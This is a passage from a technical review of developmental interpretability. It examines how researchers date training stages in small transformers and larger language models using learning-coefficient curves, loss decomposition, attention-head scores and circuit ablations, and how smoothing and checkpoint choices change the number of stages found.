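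The timing of a stage boundary may also depend on the measure. The ratio for correct words shifts between steps 230 and 250, and the number of distinct incorrect words peaks near step 250. The number of distinct correct words grows fastest between steps 250 and 400. Counting the end of that period as another boundary would give four stages instead of the study's three.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

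Both of these studies measured abilities chosen in advance. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead search for groups of examples that improve together. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), breaks down the loss by example and by direction in parameter space.

The researchers first choose the directions. At regular intervals during training, they find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding those already chosen. Networks often just oscillate along such directions, so the researchers discard any along which the average loss rises over the whole run.

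Next, the program divides each change in an example's loss among the directions. If the network moves a distance m along a direction between two checkpoints, that direction's part of the change is approximately

gm + ½λm²,

where g is the slope of the example's loss in that direction and λ is its curvature, which the program estimates from the curvature for the whole dataset. Suppose that the network moves 0.1 along each of two directions, both with curvature 4. If the slopes are −2 and 1.6, the changes are −0.18 and +0.18. The loss on this example stays the same because a gain in one direction cancels a setback in the other.

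Adding up the changes over training gives a curve for every pair of a token and a direction. For each direction, the researchers drop the tokens whose curve rises overall, then cluster the rest with HDBSCAN, which groups curves with similar shapes and timing and leaves out those that fit no group. Because they cluster each direction separately, one token can belong to several groups.

| Setting | Arithmetic | English |
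|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9 million | 40 million |
| Training steps | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Tokens examined | 5,000 | 12,600 |
| Directions before filtering | 50 | 30 |
| Tokens dropped per direction, on average | 2,361 | 6,656 |
| Smallest cluster allowed | 150 tokens | 300 tokens |

These settings limit the number of clusters. After filtering, each direction in the arithmetic experiment has 2,639 tokens left on average, enough for at most 17 clusters. Halving the minimum cluster size would raise the limit to 35. The group chose the clustering settings that worked best on arithmetic, where the skills were already known, and used similar proportions for English.

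#### Carrying a digit

In the arithmetic experiment, a three-layer transformer adds two three-digit numbers and writes a four-digit answer. For 248 + 135, it must write 0383. The answer's tens digit is 8 because the ones digits, 8 and 5, add to 13 and carry a 1. The network has to learn to add the digits at each position and to include carries.

Clustering the tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the four digit positions, which the network learns at different times, but did not separate the carries. With POLCA, the first direction separated the thousands digit, and the second produced a cluster in which 90 percent of the tokens involved a carry. The next table gives the highest share of carries in any cluster and the share of clusters whose average breakthrough comes after step 1,000, when the overall loss has levelled off. Kangaslahti and colleagues call these late events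 hidden breakthroughs.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split among 50 individual parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, directions from checkpoints in shuffled order | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| POLCA, standard directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The 51.4 percent for the ordinary loss is close to chance, since about half of the tens and hundreds digits involve a carry when the numbers are random. POLCA has an advantage in this comparison because it produces a separate set of clusters for each direction, and the table reports the best cluster across all directions. But splitting the loss among 50 parameters also gives 50 chances to find a good cluster, and its best result is much lower than POLCA's.

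The carry group is a fairly solid finding because it appears even with random directions. The number of hidden breakthroughs is less solid because it depends heavily on the directions used. For the same network and training, the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough is more than ten times as high with the standard directions as with random ones.

The definition of a hidden breakthrough is also loose. It has no minimum size, so a tiny late bend counts if it is the sharpest on its curve. It averages the dates within a cluster, so if four fifths of the tokens have their breakthrough at step 200 and the rest at step 5,000, the cluster counts as having a hidden breakthrough at step 1,160, when none of its tokens had one. The low figure for random directions suggests that noise is not the main source of the late dates. Oscillation could still produce some of them, since the standard directions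 are those with the sharpest curvature.

#### Grammatical patterns in English

The English experiment used a three-layer model of Wikipedia text. Of the 30 directions, 4 failed the filter for oscillation. To label the clusters, the researchers tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three before it. A cluster received a simple label if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70 percent of its examples at one of these positions. Of the remaining 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label.

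One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its curve had an apparent breakthrough that didn't appear in the ordinary loss on the same tokens. Along another direction, a cluster of noun phrases that rename the preceding noun moved opposite to a cluster of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Changes that helped with one pattern hurt the other, though the gains were generally larger than the losses.

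Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed breakthroughs only very early in training. POLCA finds more, but natural text has no known list of skills to compare its clusters with. The researchers also refined the cluster labels by hand after reading the ten examples nearest each cluster's centre. The experiment supports the claim that a smooth loss curve can contain separate grammatical breakthroughs, but it doesn't establish how many there are.

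### How many S-curves fit in a smooth loss

Overlapping S-curves are hard to count from their sum, and their spacing determines how visible each rise remains. In a long series of identical logistic rises at equal intervals, the slope of the sum varies less as the interval gets shorter relative to the rise time, which is the time one rise takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its height.

| Interval between midpoints | Slope of the sum, relative to its average |
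|---|---|
| Two rise times | 21% to 220% |
| One rise time | 80% to 121% |
| Half a rise time | 99.5% to 100.5% |

With two rise times between midpoints, the pauses between rises are obvious. With one rise time, each rise starts just as the previous one ends, and the slope never drops below four fifths of its average. With half a rise time, the sum is almost straight, like the sum of eight S-curves described earlier. The middle row has as many events per rise as the top row, but a plateau rule with a tolerance of a quarter of the average slope finds a boundary between each pair of consecutive rises in the top row and none in the other rows.

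Measuring the loss separately on subsets of the data can make the rises visible again. Suppose the data consist of 100 equal groups, each of which depends on a different skill. A skill's rise is 100 times as large in the loss for its own group as in the overall loss. The noise is ten times as large, because the group's average covers a hundredth as many tokens, so the rise stands out ten times as clearly.

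If the researcher divides the same data into 100 random groups, each group contains a little of every skill. Each group's loss curve then follows the same smooth trend as the overall loss, but with ten times as much noise. The breakthrough formula still returns 100 dates, most of them determined by noise. Because the formula returns one date per curve, the count always grows with the number of subsets, whether or not the subsets correspond to anything the network learns. Only a minimum breakthrough size, together with a rule for merging dates that are close together, can prevent this.

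### An objection to discrete stages

One objection to the five stages of the two-layer language run rests on the same reasoning. In *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024), one of two fictional speakers cites that run as a case where researchers used the LLC and other methods to identify discrete phases. A commenter in the dialogue's forum discussion replied that the phases were only roughly discrete and that a simpler account explained them better.

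On this account, an ability often needs several components, and progress on each is slow until the others are partly in place. Learning therefore follows an S-curve, as with the two weights in the linear network. In the language run, the network could learn longer sequences only once it could use token positions, and induction developed along with the previous-token head. The apparent stages are the periods when successive components become useful.

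The commenter also expected most important behaviours to develop across a large share of the parameters, either without a clear transition or through a huge number of small transitions that blur together. The commenter estimated that each known transition takes up more than about 5 percent of training on a logarithmic time axis. If so, at most about 20 transitions can occur without overlapping, and a network that learns hundreds of things must learn many of them at the same time.

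A researcher involved in the LLC work accepted the concern that there might be too many transitions, but pointed to a prediction, made in 2023 before the two example runs, that some stages would have a nearly constant loss and a falling LLC. The researcher counted three stages of the example runs (LM3, LR3 and LR4) as examples, and argued that it would be hard to know in advance which of thousands of other metrics would reveal these changes.

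The regression run supports this reply because the LLC falls by a large amount while the loss barely changes, and a theory about S-curves in performance gives no reason to expect that. The language run gives weaker support because the dip in LM3 is small and the loss falls at the same time. Neither run refutes the objection. Overlapping rises can leave occasional gaps, and a plateau rule will find those gaps whether or not the periods between them are single events.

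The researcher's answer to the problem of too many transitions was to measure the LLC for only some of the weights or some of the data. This could separate changes that overlap in the LLC of the whole network. But it also produces a new curve for each part of the network and each subset of the data, so the number of stages again depends on how many curves a researcher examines.

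## Formation of mechanisms

Some researchers identify a mechanism, which is a set of network components that together carry out a known computation, and treat the period in which it forms as a stage. They do this because a behavioural probe can show when a new ability appears, but not what changed inside the network to produce it.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three phases that researchers found in 2023 in tasks such as modular addition, which Hu and colleagues also used in their experiments. The network first memorizes its training examples. It then builds a circuit that also works for new inputs, while keeping the memorized answers, and finally removes those answers. This account explains what the network is computing in each phase, which a hidden Markov state fitted to weight statistics does not. But the review calls the phases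 continuous, so researchers still have to decide when a circuit counts as formed.

### Scores for attention heads

Hoogland and colleagues used several scores to follow the induction circuit in the two-layer language run. For the previous-token score, they generated 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded how much attention each head gave from the last position to the token just before it. A head's attention weights at one position add up to 1, so a head that attends only to the previous token scores 1.

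The prefix-matching score for induction heads uses another 10,000 random sequences. In each, a token A appears twice, with a token B right after the first A. The paper says the score measures how strongly a head attends from the second A to the first. This description is probably a slip, because an induction head attends to B, the token it has to copy, whereas a head that attends to the first A is a duplicate-token head.

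The composition score needs no text at all, because it compares the weights of two heads. One matrix, W_OV, determines what the earlier head writes into the information stored at a token. Another, W_QK, determines which tokens the later head attends to. An induction head finds the right token only if its W_QK responds to what the previous-token head wrote. The score is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖),

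where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each matrix used a single direction, the score would be the cosine of the angle between the direction that the earlier head writes and the one that the later head reads, ignoring the sign. It would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. This network stores 256 numbers per token, and two unrelated directions in a space of that size typically score about 1/16. Real heads use many directions, which lowers the highest possible score, so a composition score means little until one compares it with the scores of other pairs of heads.

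A head can have a high score even if the network does not depend on it. To test for dependence, researchers ablate the head by replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated text, and then measure how much the loss rises.

### Dating the induction circuit

The circuit in this run consists of two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. The next table shows when each measurement changes. The ablation result comes from *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study of the same network. The in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, so it falls as the network benefits more from earlier text.

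| Measurement | Main change | LLC stage |
|---|---|---|
| Composition of the later induction heads with first-layer heads | Begins to rise near step 900 | LM2 |
| Previous-token score | Rises between steps 6,500 and 17,000 | LM3 and LM4 |
| Loss increase from ablating the previous-token heads | Rises between steps 8,500 and 17,000 | LM4 |
| Prefix-matching score | Rises between steps 8,500 and 17,000 | LM4 |
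| In-context learning score | Falls between steps 8,500 and 17,000 | LM4 |

The composition score shows the circuit forming between steps 900 and 17,000, a period that covers three LLC stages. The prefix-matching score shows it forming within only one of those stages, LM4. The longer period is more than four times as long as the shorter one on a logarithmic axis.

The date based on composition scores may be too early. The heads that become induction heads at first also compose with other first-layer heads, and those scores drop only in later stages, while composition with the previous-token heads continues. The rise near step 900 could therefore be the start of general communication between the layers. Ablation may date the previous-token heads too late, because their output contributes little to induction until the induction heads can use it.

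If only the circuit's formation counts, the run has three stages (before, during and after), whichever score sets the starting date. If boundaries mark the start of each new development and the end of the circuit's formation, the run has five stages, with boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. These are also the four LLC boundaries, but the match is limited evidence of agreement because Hoogland and colleagues report which LLC stage each change falls in, so the dates in the table come from the LLC curve. The changes in the scores fit the boundaries less neatly. For example, some first-layer heads already begin to attend more to the previous token in LM2.

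The match also fails in the other direction, because no known mechanism explains why the LLC falls in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be involved. Wang and colleagues repeated the LLC estimates with other kinds of text, and for many of them, including simple stories and computer code, the fall in LM3 flattened out. They attribute this more to a change in the sampler's settings than to the texts. If a flat stretch replaces the fall, a plateau rule gives one boundary there instead of two, and the run has four stages.

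The main limit of the rule is that researchers can count only mechanisms they already know how to measure. Hoogland and colleagues found no mechanism for LM5, and they might have found none for LM4 without the prefix-matching score, which comes from Olsson and colleagues' earlier work on induction heads. The rule's advantage is that it identifies what formed, down to particular heads that a researcher can remove to test the claim, whereas a plateau in the LLC shows only that something may have finished.

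### The learning coefficient of a single head

In the published version of their study, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) look for changes in individual heads without a separate score for each function. They estimate a refined LLC, for which the random walk changes only one head's weights. They can also compute the loss on a different kind of text to see how much the head matters there.

The refined values don't add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the linear network with two weights, the loss ½(s − uv)² is lowest along the curve uv = s. Only movement across the curve raises the loss, so the LLC is ½. With v fixed, any change in u raises the loss quadratically, so the refined LLC of u is ½. The same is true of v with u fixed, so the refined values sum to 1. The whole-network LLC curve is therefore not the sum of the per-head LLC curves, and a turn in one need not appear in the other.

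The curves of the language network's 16 heads are similar at first and then diverge. A clustering algorithm that compared only these curves sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. The researchers had determined the functions separately, by ablating each head and examining the 1,000 predictions this affected most. Besides the previous-token and induction heads, one head attends almost entirely to the current token. The other eleven mostly predict multigrams, which are common sequences of usually three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps.

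The curves also separate events that the whole-network curve merges. On computer code, the refined LLC of one induction head peaks several thousand steps after the other's. Ablation supports this difference in timing, because with either head removed, the in-context learning score falls when the remaining head develops. When the random walk moves both heads' weights together, the curve turns only at the end of the score's ordinary fall. A plateau rule would thus find two boundaries using the separate curves but only one using the joint curve.

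Per-head curves can therefore give more boundaries than a single curve for the whole network, but it is unclear how many more. Curves for heads of the same type tend to turn at similar times, which limits the number of distinct boundaries, but 16 noisy curves are more likely than one to produce a false boundary. Wang and colleagues use the curves to compare heads, and keep stages LM1 to LM5 as the background for their plots.

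### A second circuit

The group also used the refined LLC to find a mechanism nobody had measured. A single attention head can predict simple multigrams, but more complex ones may need heads in both layers. With nested brackets, for example, the network has to keep track of which bracket to close next.

To look for such cooperation, the researchers estimated each head's refined LLC on text from a one-layer transformer, which can predict only the simpler multigrams. In LM3, the values began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads and to rise for the second-layer ones. The second-layer values began to fall in LM5, though by less. They interpreted this as a sign that first-layer heads were giving up some simple multigrams to support the second layer.

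Individual heads fit that reading. At step 8,500, one first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head that had shown no involvement at step 8,500 made that prediction instead. Another first-layer head changed from completing words such as "transformation" to supporting a second-layer head that matches brackets.

The group tested this support by ablating the first-layer multigram heads only in the input to the bracket-matching head, leaving their other effects intact. With nested brackets, the loss after ablation began to rise around the time the first-layer heads seemed to change roles. With simple brackets, the ablation hurt performance during LM4 but had little effect by the end of LM5. Composition between the multigram heads of the two layers fell in LM2 and began to rise again in LM4. These results are good evidence that the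 heads came to work together, and that more changed in the last part of training than the original metrics suggested. They don't show exactly when the change happened, because the group compared the heads' roles only at steps 8,500 and 50,000.

Counting stages is harder with a second circuit, because its formation overlaps with that of the first. Suppose that the induction circuit forms from step 900 to step 17,000, and the multigram circuit from step 8,500 until the end of training. The run then has four stages: neither circuit forming, only the induction circuit, both, and only the multigram circuit. Each further mechanism that researchers identify can add up to two boundaries, so the count can rise as they learn more about the network.

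### Holding part of a circuit fixed

Scores from saved checkpoints show that changes occurred together, but not which ones were necessary for the circuit to form. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested this by controlling parts of a network during training. Their two-layer transformer is given two images with random labels from a set of five, then a third image from the same class as one of the first two, and has to output the matching label. Accuracy first levels off at 50 percent, when the network uses only the two labels in the sequence but does not reliably pick the correct one. It then rises abruptly to 99.99 percent as induction heads form.

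To study the rise, the researchers clamped some of the network's internal activations, holding them at chosen values while the rest of the network learned. They identified three subcircuits that each develop smoothly, and argue that the abrupt change may come from how they interact. One of the three copies the label to the output, a step that earlier work had mostly treated as easy.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen and why clamping helps. Suppose a circuit's strength is the product of three parts, each of which grows steadily from 0 to 1 over the same period. Each part is half formed halfway through, but the circuit reaches half strength only after 79 percent of the period. A boundary based on the parts would therefore come much earlier than one based on the whole circuit. If a researcher clamps two of the parts at 1, the circuit's strength follows the third part exactly. The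 experiment also fits the forum commenter's account of why abilities in the language run appear late.

Ablation can miss a mechanism. In the same study, several second-layer heads became induction heads, but removing any one of them except the strongest had almost no effect because the others compensated. Removing the strongest left accuracy at about 98 percent, roughly the same as keeping only the strongest. A rule that counted a head as formed only when its removal damaged performance would exclude most of these heads, so Singh and colleagues also measured what each head could do alone.

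They then trained the network from the same starting parameters with only one second-layer head active at a time. Every head eventually learned the task, but the rise came later than with all eight active, and at a different time for each head. The second head to emerge in the full network was the third slowest to learn alone. When a head forms therefore depends on which other heads are learning alongside it.

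Changing the training data can also change when a mechanism forms. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) selects natural training examples by their effect on a chosen circuit. Examples selected using a checkpoint from the period when the circuit was forming made it form faster. After the selection ended, the network kept an advantage on held-out text through ordinary training up to 100 billion tokens. This is better evidence that the formation period matters than curves that change at the same time, because a change made during that period had a lasting effect.

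### Circuits and features in larger models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, used attention scores to look for induction heads and attention sinks in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, three public language models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. Attention sinks are heads that give much of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the right token more than 50 times as strongly as to a baseline of other tokens.

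In OLMo, the induction circuit appeared by 23 billion training tokens, but attention sinks did not make up half of all heads until 264 billion. Xu concludes that these are separate transitions. If both count as stage boundaries, OLMo's training has three stages, compared with two if only induction counts.

The dates are approximate because Xu used only ten checkpoints per model. The last checkpoints before the two transitions are at 10 and 117 billion tokens, so the second transition came after somewhere between 5 and 26 times as many tokens as the first. Xu calls the growth of attention sinks in OLMo sharp because their share rose from 7 to 70 percent between neighbouring checkpoints, but those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart. In OLMoE, the induction circuit was already present in the first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so it could have formed at any point before then.

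A circuit can also gain and lose heads after it forms. Xu found that early checkpoints already contained about two thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit. But only about a third of all the heads in either the early or the final circuit were in both, because many early heads later dropped out. Some early heads became attention sinks, and ablation showed that induction no longer depended on them. Others became duplicate-token heads and were still needed, although they no longer passed the induction test. A score for one type of head can therefore make a mechanism appear to break up when the network has only reorganized it.

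*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a related change in OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters. One task it tested was identifying the indirect object of a sentence, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. From 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training phase, the circuit for this task scored 50 to 70 percent on a measure of how necessary it was. After the final phase, which used selected data and a falling learning rate, it scored only 9 to 13 percent. If a mechanism counts as existing only while the task depends on it, the final phase must be counted as a separate stage.

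Such ablations need a control, because removing enough of any network damages it. On a multiple-choice task about colours, ablating a circuit from the top 30 percent of components cut the model's accuracy from 93–98 percent to 28–30 percent, while a random ablation of the same size cut it to 38–63 percent. With a circuit from the top 10 percent, the random ablation did as much damage, so the result was not evidence that the circuit mattered more than other components.

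Xu's scores can detect only the types of head they were designed for. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a method that can also find features nobody has named. It trains a crosscoder, a network that learns a shared set of features from the activations of several checkpoints. It then estimates how much each feature contributes to a task at each checkpoint, which indicates whether the feature emerged, persisted or disappeared. But *Crosscoding Through Time* chooses the checkpoints beforehand, from jumps in task accuracy and in the similarity of activations. Those two curves therefore determine where the boundaries can be, and the crosscoder describes what changed between the chosen checkpoints.

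## How smoothing, tolerance, checkpoint spacing and the time axis move the count

A plateau rule can be applied without a list of known mechanisms, but the number of stages it gives depends on the settings that Hoogland and colleagues name: checkpoint spacing, smoothing, the time axis and the tolerance.

Their stage table for the two-layer language run is enough to show how much each setting can matter, if we assume that the LLC changes at a steady rate within each stage. The results illustrate how the rule behaves and are not a new analysis of the run. The next table gives each stage's length in natural-log units, where one unit is a 2.7-fold increase in the step number, and its average slope on both time axes. It omits LM1 because that stage starts at step 0, where the logarithm is undefined.

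| Stage | Length (log units) | LLC change per log unit | LLC change per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM2 | 1.98 | +11.4 | +4.0 |
| LM3 | 0.27 | −5.9 | −0.79 |
| LM4 | 0.69 | +12.4 | +1.0 |
| LM5 | 1.08 | +1.6 | +0.05 |

### Tolerance

The boundaries at steps 900 and 17,000 are pauses in a rising curve, so they count only if the tolerance is high enough. Hoogland and colleagues describe all the boundaries in this run as places where the slope crosses zero. But if the slope crossed zero at either of these steps, it would have to cross back later in the same stage, which would add a boundary that the table doesn't have.

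The count therefore depends on how the tolerance compares with the lowest slope at each of these two pauses. The run has three stages if the tolerance is below both values, four if it is between them, and five if it is above both.

How low the slope gets may depend on details that have little to do with development. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their small vocabulary made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent, because each pair of neighbouring tokens is rarer with a larger vocabulary. If so, the same tolerance could give five stages with one tokenizer and four with another.

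The group also trained a one-layer version of the network. Its predictions come closest to bigram statistics at step 900, as in the two-layer network. But its LLC appears to fall between steps 400 and 900, so step 900 is its second boundary instead of its first. If the LLC rises again afterwards, that boundary is a trough, and no tolerance can remove it. The group did not investigate the fall closely.

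A high tolerance causes a different problem in LM5, where the average slope is only 1.6. If the tolerance is higher than that, almost any small dip in the slope counts as a pause, whether it comes from the network or from noise in the estimates. A useful tolerance has to be higher than the slope at the real pauses and lower than the ordinary slope of a slow stage, and such a value may not exist.

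### False plateaus in smoothed noise

Without smoothing, a plateau rule would be useless because it would count turning points caused by noise. Suppose the estimates at 500 checkpoints have independent noise and no trend. Any three neighbouring estimates are equally likely to come in any order, and in four of the six possible orders the middle one is the highest or the lowest. On average, about two thirds of the checkpoints, or 332, would be turning points.

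Smoothing reduces this number but doesn't bring it to zero. Rice's formula, which Stephen Rice published in 1944 in work on electrical noise, gives the number that remains. For a smooth random curve Y that varies around zero with a normal distribution, the average number of zero crossings per unit of time is

(1/π) × (standard deviation of Y′) / (standard deviation of Y),

where Y′ is the rate at which Y changes. A turning point of the LLC curve is a zero crossing of its slope, so here Y is the slope. If a researcher smooths independent noise with a Gaussian average of width h, the ratio of the standard deviations is √(3/2)/h. The smoothed noise then has about

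0.39/h

turning points per log unit.

With a smoothing width of h = 0.1, about two thirds of the weight comes from checkpoints within 10 percent of the current step, such as steps 9,000 to 11,000 around step 10,000. Steps 100 to 50,000 span 6.2 natural log units. Even if the LLC had no trend over this period, noise would give the smoothed curve about 48 turning points with h = 0.05, 24 with h = 0.1 and 5 with h = 0.5.

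This result doesn't depend on the size of the noise. Running more random walks at each checkpoint makes the false peaks and troughs smaller, but on a perfectly flat stretch it doesn't make them rarer, and a rule that accepts every zero of the slope counts them all, whatever their size. Hoogland and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, which is a different kind of smoother, so the constant 0.39 may not apply exactly. The same principle still applies, because any smoother leaves some fluctuations slower than its own width.

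A trend helps, because noise then has to cancel the trend before the slope can reach zero. If the trend has slope m, the number of turning points is multiplied by

exp(−m²/(2v)), with v = σ²δ / (4√π h³).

Here v is the variance of the smoothed slope, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each estimate, and δ is the spacing between checkpoints in log units. Both σ and δ affect v, but the smoothing width h affects it most, since doubling h divides v by eight.

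### The conflict between LM3 and LM5

Suppose the LLC estimates have independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 and the checkpoints are 0.05 log units apart. With h = 0.1, the standard deviation of the smoothed slope is 5.3. On average, the noise produces 0.8 false turning points in LM2, where the trend is 11.4, and 4 in LM5, where the trend is only 1.6. LM5 has more of these false boundaries, even though it is shorter, because it is nearly flat.

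Widening the average to h = 0.3 reduces the number in LM5 to 0.4 but also removes LM3, which lasts only 0.27 log units and lies between two steep rises. At LM3's midpoint, the smoothed slope is a weighted mean of the slopes inside the stage (−5.9) and outside it (about +11.9). It stays negative only if LM3 gets at least 67 percent of the weight, which a Gaussian average gives it only when h is below about 0.14.

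| Smoothing width h | False turning points in LM2 | False turning points in LM5 | Smoothed slope in the middle of LM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.6 | 8.4 | −5.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.0 | −2.7 |
| 0.14 | 0.01 | 2.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.2 | Almost 0 | 1.4 | +3.1 |
| 0.3 | Almost 0 | 0.4 | +5.8 |

No width in this table works for both LM3 and LM5. Every width that preserves the fall in LM3 leaves more than two false boundaries in LM5, and the width that removes nearly all of LM5's false boundaries makes LM3 appear as a slower part of one long rise.

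Raising the tolerance can partly compensate for wide smoothing. With h = 0.2, the slope in LM3 no longer reaches zero but still has a minimum of 3.1. A tolerance of 4 would accept this minimum as a pause, so the rule would report one boundary where there had been two. But 4 is far above the average slope in LM5, so the same tolerance would produce false pauses there. Even with h = 0.3, raising the tolerance from zero to 2 increases the expected number of false boundaries in LM5 from 0.4 to 1.1.

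Smoothing also makes real pauses less flat. If the slope near a pause is d + kx², where x is the distance from the pause in log units, Gaussian smoothing with standard deviation h raises the lowest slope from d to d + kh². For a sharp pause with d = 0.5 and k = 40, the lowest slope becomes 0.9 when h = 0.1 and 4.1 when h = 0.3, so the pause counts under a tolerance of 1 in the first case but not in the second. Researchers therefore need to choose the smoothing before the tolerance.

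Researchers can smooth more heavily later in training, as Hoogland and colleagues did for essential dynamics. A narrow averaging window around step 7,500 and a wide one after step 17,000 would keep LM3 and remove most false boundaries in LM5. But researchers then have to decide where to change the width, and it is easiest to do so by looking at the stages they hope to keep.

### Checkpoint spacing

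LM3 ends at a step number only 1.31 times the one where it starts, so widely spaced checkpoints can miss it even if the estimates have no noise. If the only checkpoints were at powers of two, then under the steady-rate assumption the LLC would have risen by the following amounts since the start of training.

| Step | Rise in LLC since step 0 |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 27.9 |
| 2,048 | 35.8 |
| 4,096 | 43.6 |
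| 8,192 | 47.5 |
| 16,384 | 55.5 |
| 32,768 | 57.0 |

The LLC rises from each checkpoint to the next because the peak at step 6,500 falls between the checkpoints at steps 4,096 and 8,192. By step 8,192 the LLC has dropped from its peak but is still higher than at step 4,096, so a rule with zero tolerance would find one stage. To have at least two checkpoints inside LM3 wherever the series starts, each checkpoint's step number must be at most 1.14 times the previous one, which takes about 48 checkpoints between steps 100 and 50,000. Noise would raise the number of checkpoints needed.

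On a logarithmic axis, checkpoints saved every 100 steps are far apart early in training and close together later. There are only nine checkpoints from step 100 to step 900, and at step 500 a smoothing average with h = 0.1 gives nearly all its weight to one of them. Stage LM3 contains about 20 checkpoints, and stage LM5 contains about 330.

Checkpoints in the middle of stage LM5 are about 0.0034 log units apart, so the stage has roughly 15 times as many as in the earlier calculation. With independent noise and h = 0.1, this reduces the expected number of false turning points only from 4 to 2. Using every saved checkpoint, one every 10 steps, would bring that number close to zero but multiply the sampling time by ten.

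Even that improvement requires the noise to be independent between neighbouring checkpoints, and reusing the same random numbers at every checkpoint makes the errors in their estimates similar. Hoogland and colleagues compared reused with fresh random numbers in the regression run. The curves had the same shape and barely differed except near the end of training, where fresh numbers gave noisier estimates. Shared errors reduce the jitter between checkpoints and therefore the number of false turns. But averaging over neighbours no longer removes these errors, so a slow drift in them can look like a real rise or fall.

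If a researcher sets the smoothing width as a number of checkpoints, saving checkpoints more often would also increase the number of stages found, even if the network and the noise stay the same. A weighted average over about ten checkpoints covers half as much training time when checkpoints are saved twice as often. By Rice's formula, a flat stretch then has twice as many false turning points.

### Plain or logarithmic time

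The slope against ln t is the slope against t multiplied by t. Both slopes are zero at the same points, so changing the axis doesn't move the turning points of a given curve. It does change which pauses pass the tolerance and how smoothing affects the curve.

A fixed tolerance for pauses on the plain axis is strict early in training and lenient later. A tolerance of 0.1 per 1,000 steps is equivalent to 0.09 per log unit at step 900, which only a nearly perfect pause would meet, but to 1.7 at step 17,000 and 5 at step 50,000. The average slope in LM5 is 0.05 per 1,000 steps, half the tolerance, so any local minimum of the slope in that stage is likely to pass.

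The axis can also make a pause appear or disappear. The plateau rule requires the slope to be at a local minimum, and a minimum on one axis need not be a minimum on the other. Take a pause whose slope per log unit is again d + kx². Dividing by t adds a steady decline, so the slope per step goes on falling after the pause until the recovery outweighs the decline. The minimum on the plain axis comes later, at

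x = 1 − √(1 − d/k),

and exists only if d is smaller than k. With d = 1 and k = 2, a pause at step 17,000 on the logarithmic axis moves to about step 22,800 on the plain axis. With d = 1 and k = 0.8, the slope per step falls the whole time and the pause disappears. Sharp pauses hardly move, so a pause like the one at the end of LM1, where the LLC soon rises steeply again, should be safer than one that leads into a slow stage such as LM5.

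Smoothing over a fixed number of steps has an even larger effect on the count. A width of 850 steps matches h = 0.1 at step 8,500. At step 900 it covers nearly the whole of LM1 and would blur any pause there, but it is narrow compared with LM5's 33,000 steps. With checkpoints every 100 steps and the same noise as before, LM5 would have about 15 false turning points, compared with 2 when h = 0.1 on the logarithmic axis.

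The logarithmic axis suits this run better because development slows down over time, but it compresses late training. The 100 steps from 100 to 200 take up as much of the axis as the 25,000 steps from 25,000 to 50,000, so a late event of ordinary length in steps is very short on this axis, and smoothing can easily remove it.

### How many stages each setting gives

The table below lists the counts for the language run. All but the published count are illustrations from the steady-rate version of the LLC curve. Where there is noise, it has a standard deviation of 2 and is independent between checkpoints. The counts in those cases are averages that exclude any false boundaries in LM1.

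| Settings | Stages |
|---|---|
| Published settings | 5 |
| Tolerance that accepts only one of the two pauses | 4 |
| Zero tolerance, h below 0.14, no noise | 3 |
| Zero tolerance, h above 0.14, no noise | 1 |
| Zero tolerance, checkpoints at powers of two, no noise | 1 |
| Zero tolerance, h = 0.1, noise, checkpoints 0.05 log units apart | About 8 |
| Zero tolerance, h = 0.1, noise, checkpoints every 100 steps | About 6 |
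| Zero tolerance, smoothing over 850 steps, noise, checkpoints every 100 steps | About 18 |

The wrong settings can still give a count close to the published five. With h = 0.1 and checkpoints every 100 steps, the average is about six stages, but only two of the five boundaries are real, and neither is the pause at step 900 or the one at step 17,000.

### Using every smoothing width at once

Statisticians face the same problem when they count peaks in noisy data. *The Jensen Effect and Functional Single Index Models* (2019) credits Probal Chaudhuri and Steve Marron with a 1999 solution, which was to examine a range of reasonable smoothing widths instead of choosing one.

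The SiZer method (short for "significant zero crossings") borrows the idea of a family of smoothed curves from computer vision, according to *A Review of Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to Econometrics* (2012).

SiZer estimates the slope at every time and for every width h, together with a confidence interval. *SiZer for time series* (2007) gives the interval as

estimated slope ± q(h) × its standard deviation,

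where q(h) sets the level of confidence. The interval is for the slope of the smoothed version of the true curve, not of the true curve itself. This avoids a difficulty with ordinary intervals, because smoothing biases an estimate of the true slope, as it does in LM3, but the estimate has no bias as a measure of the smoothed slope.

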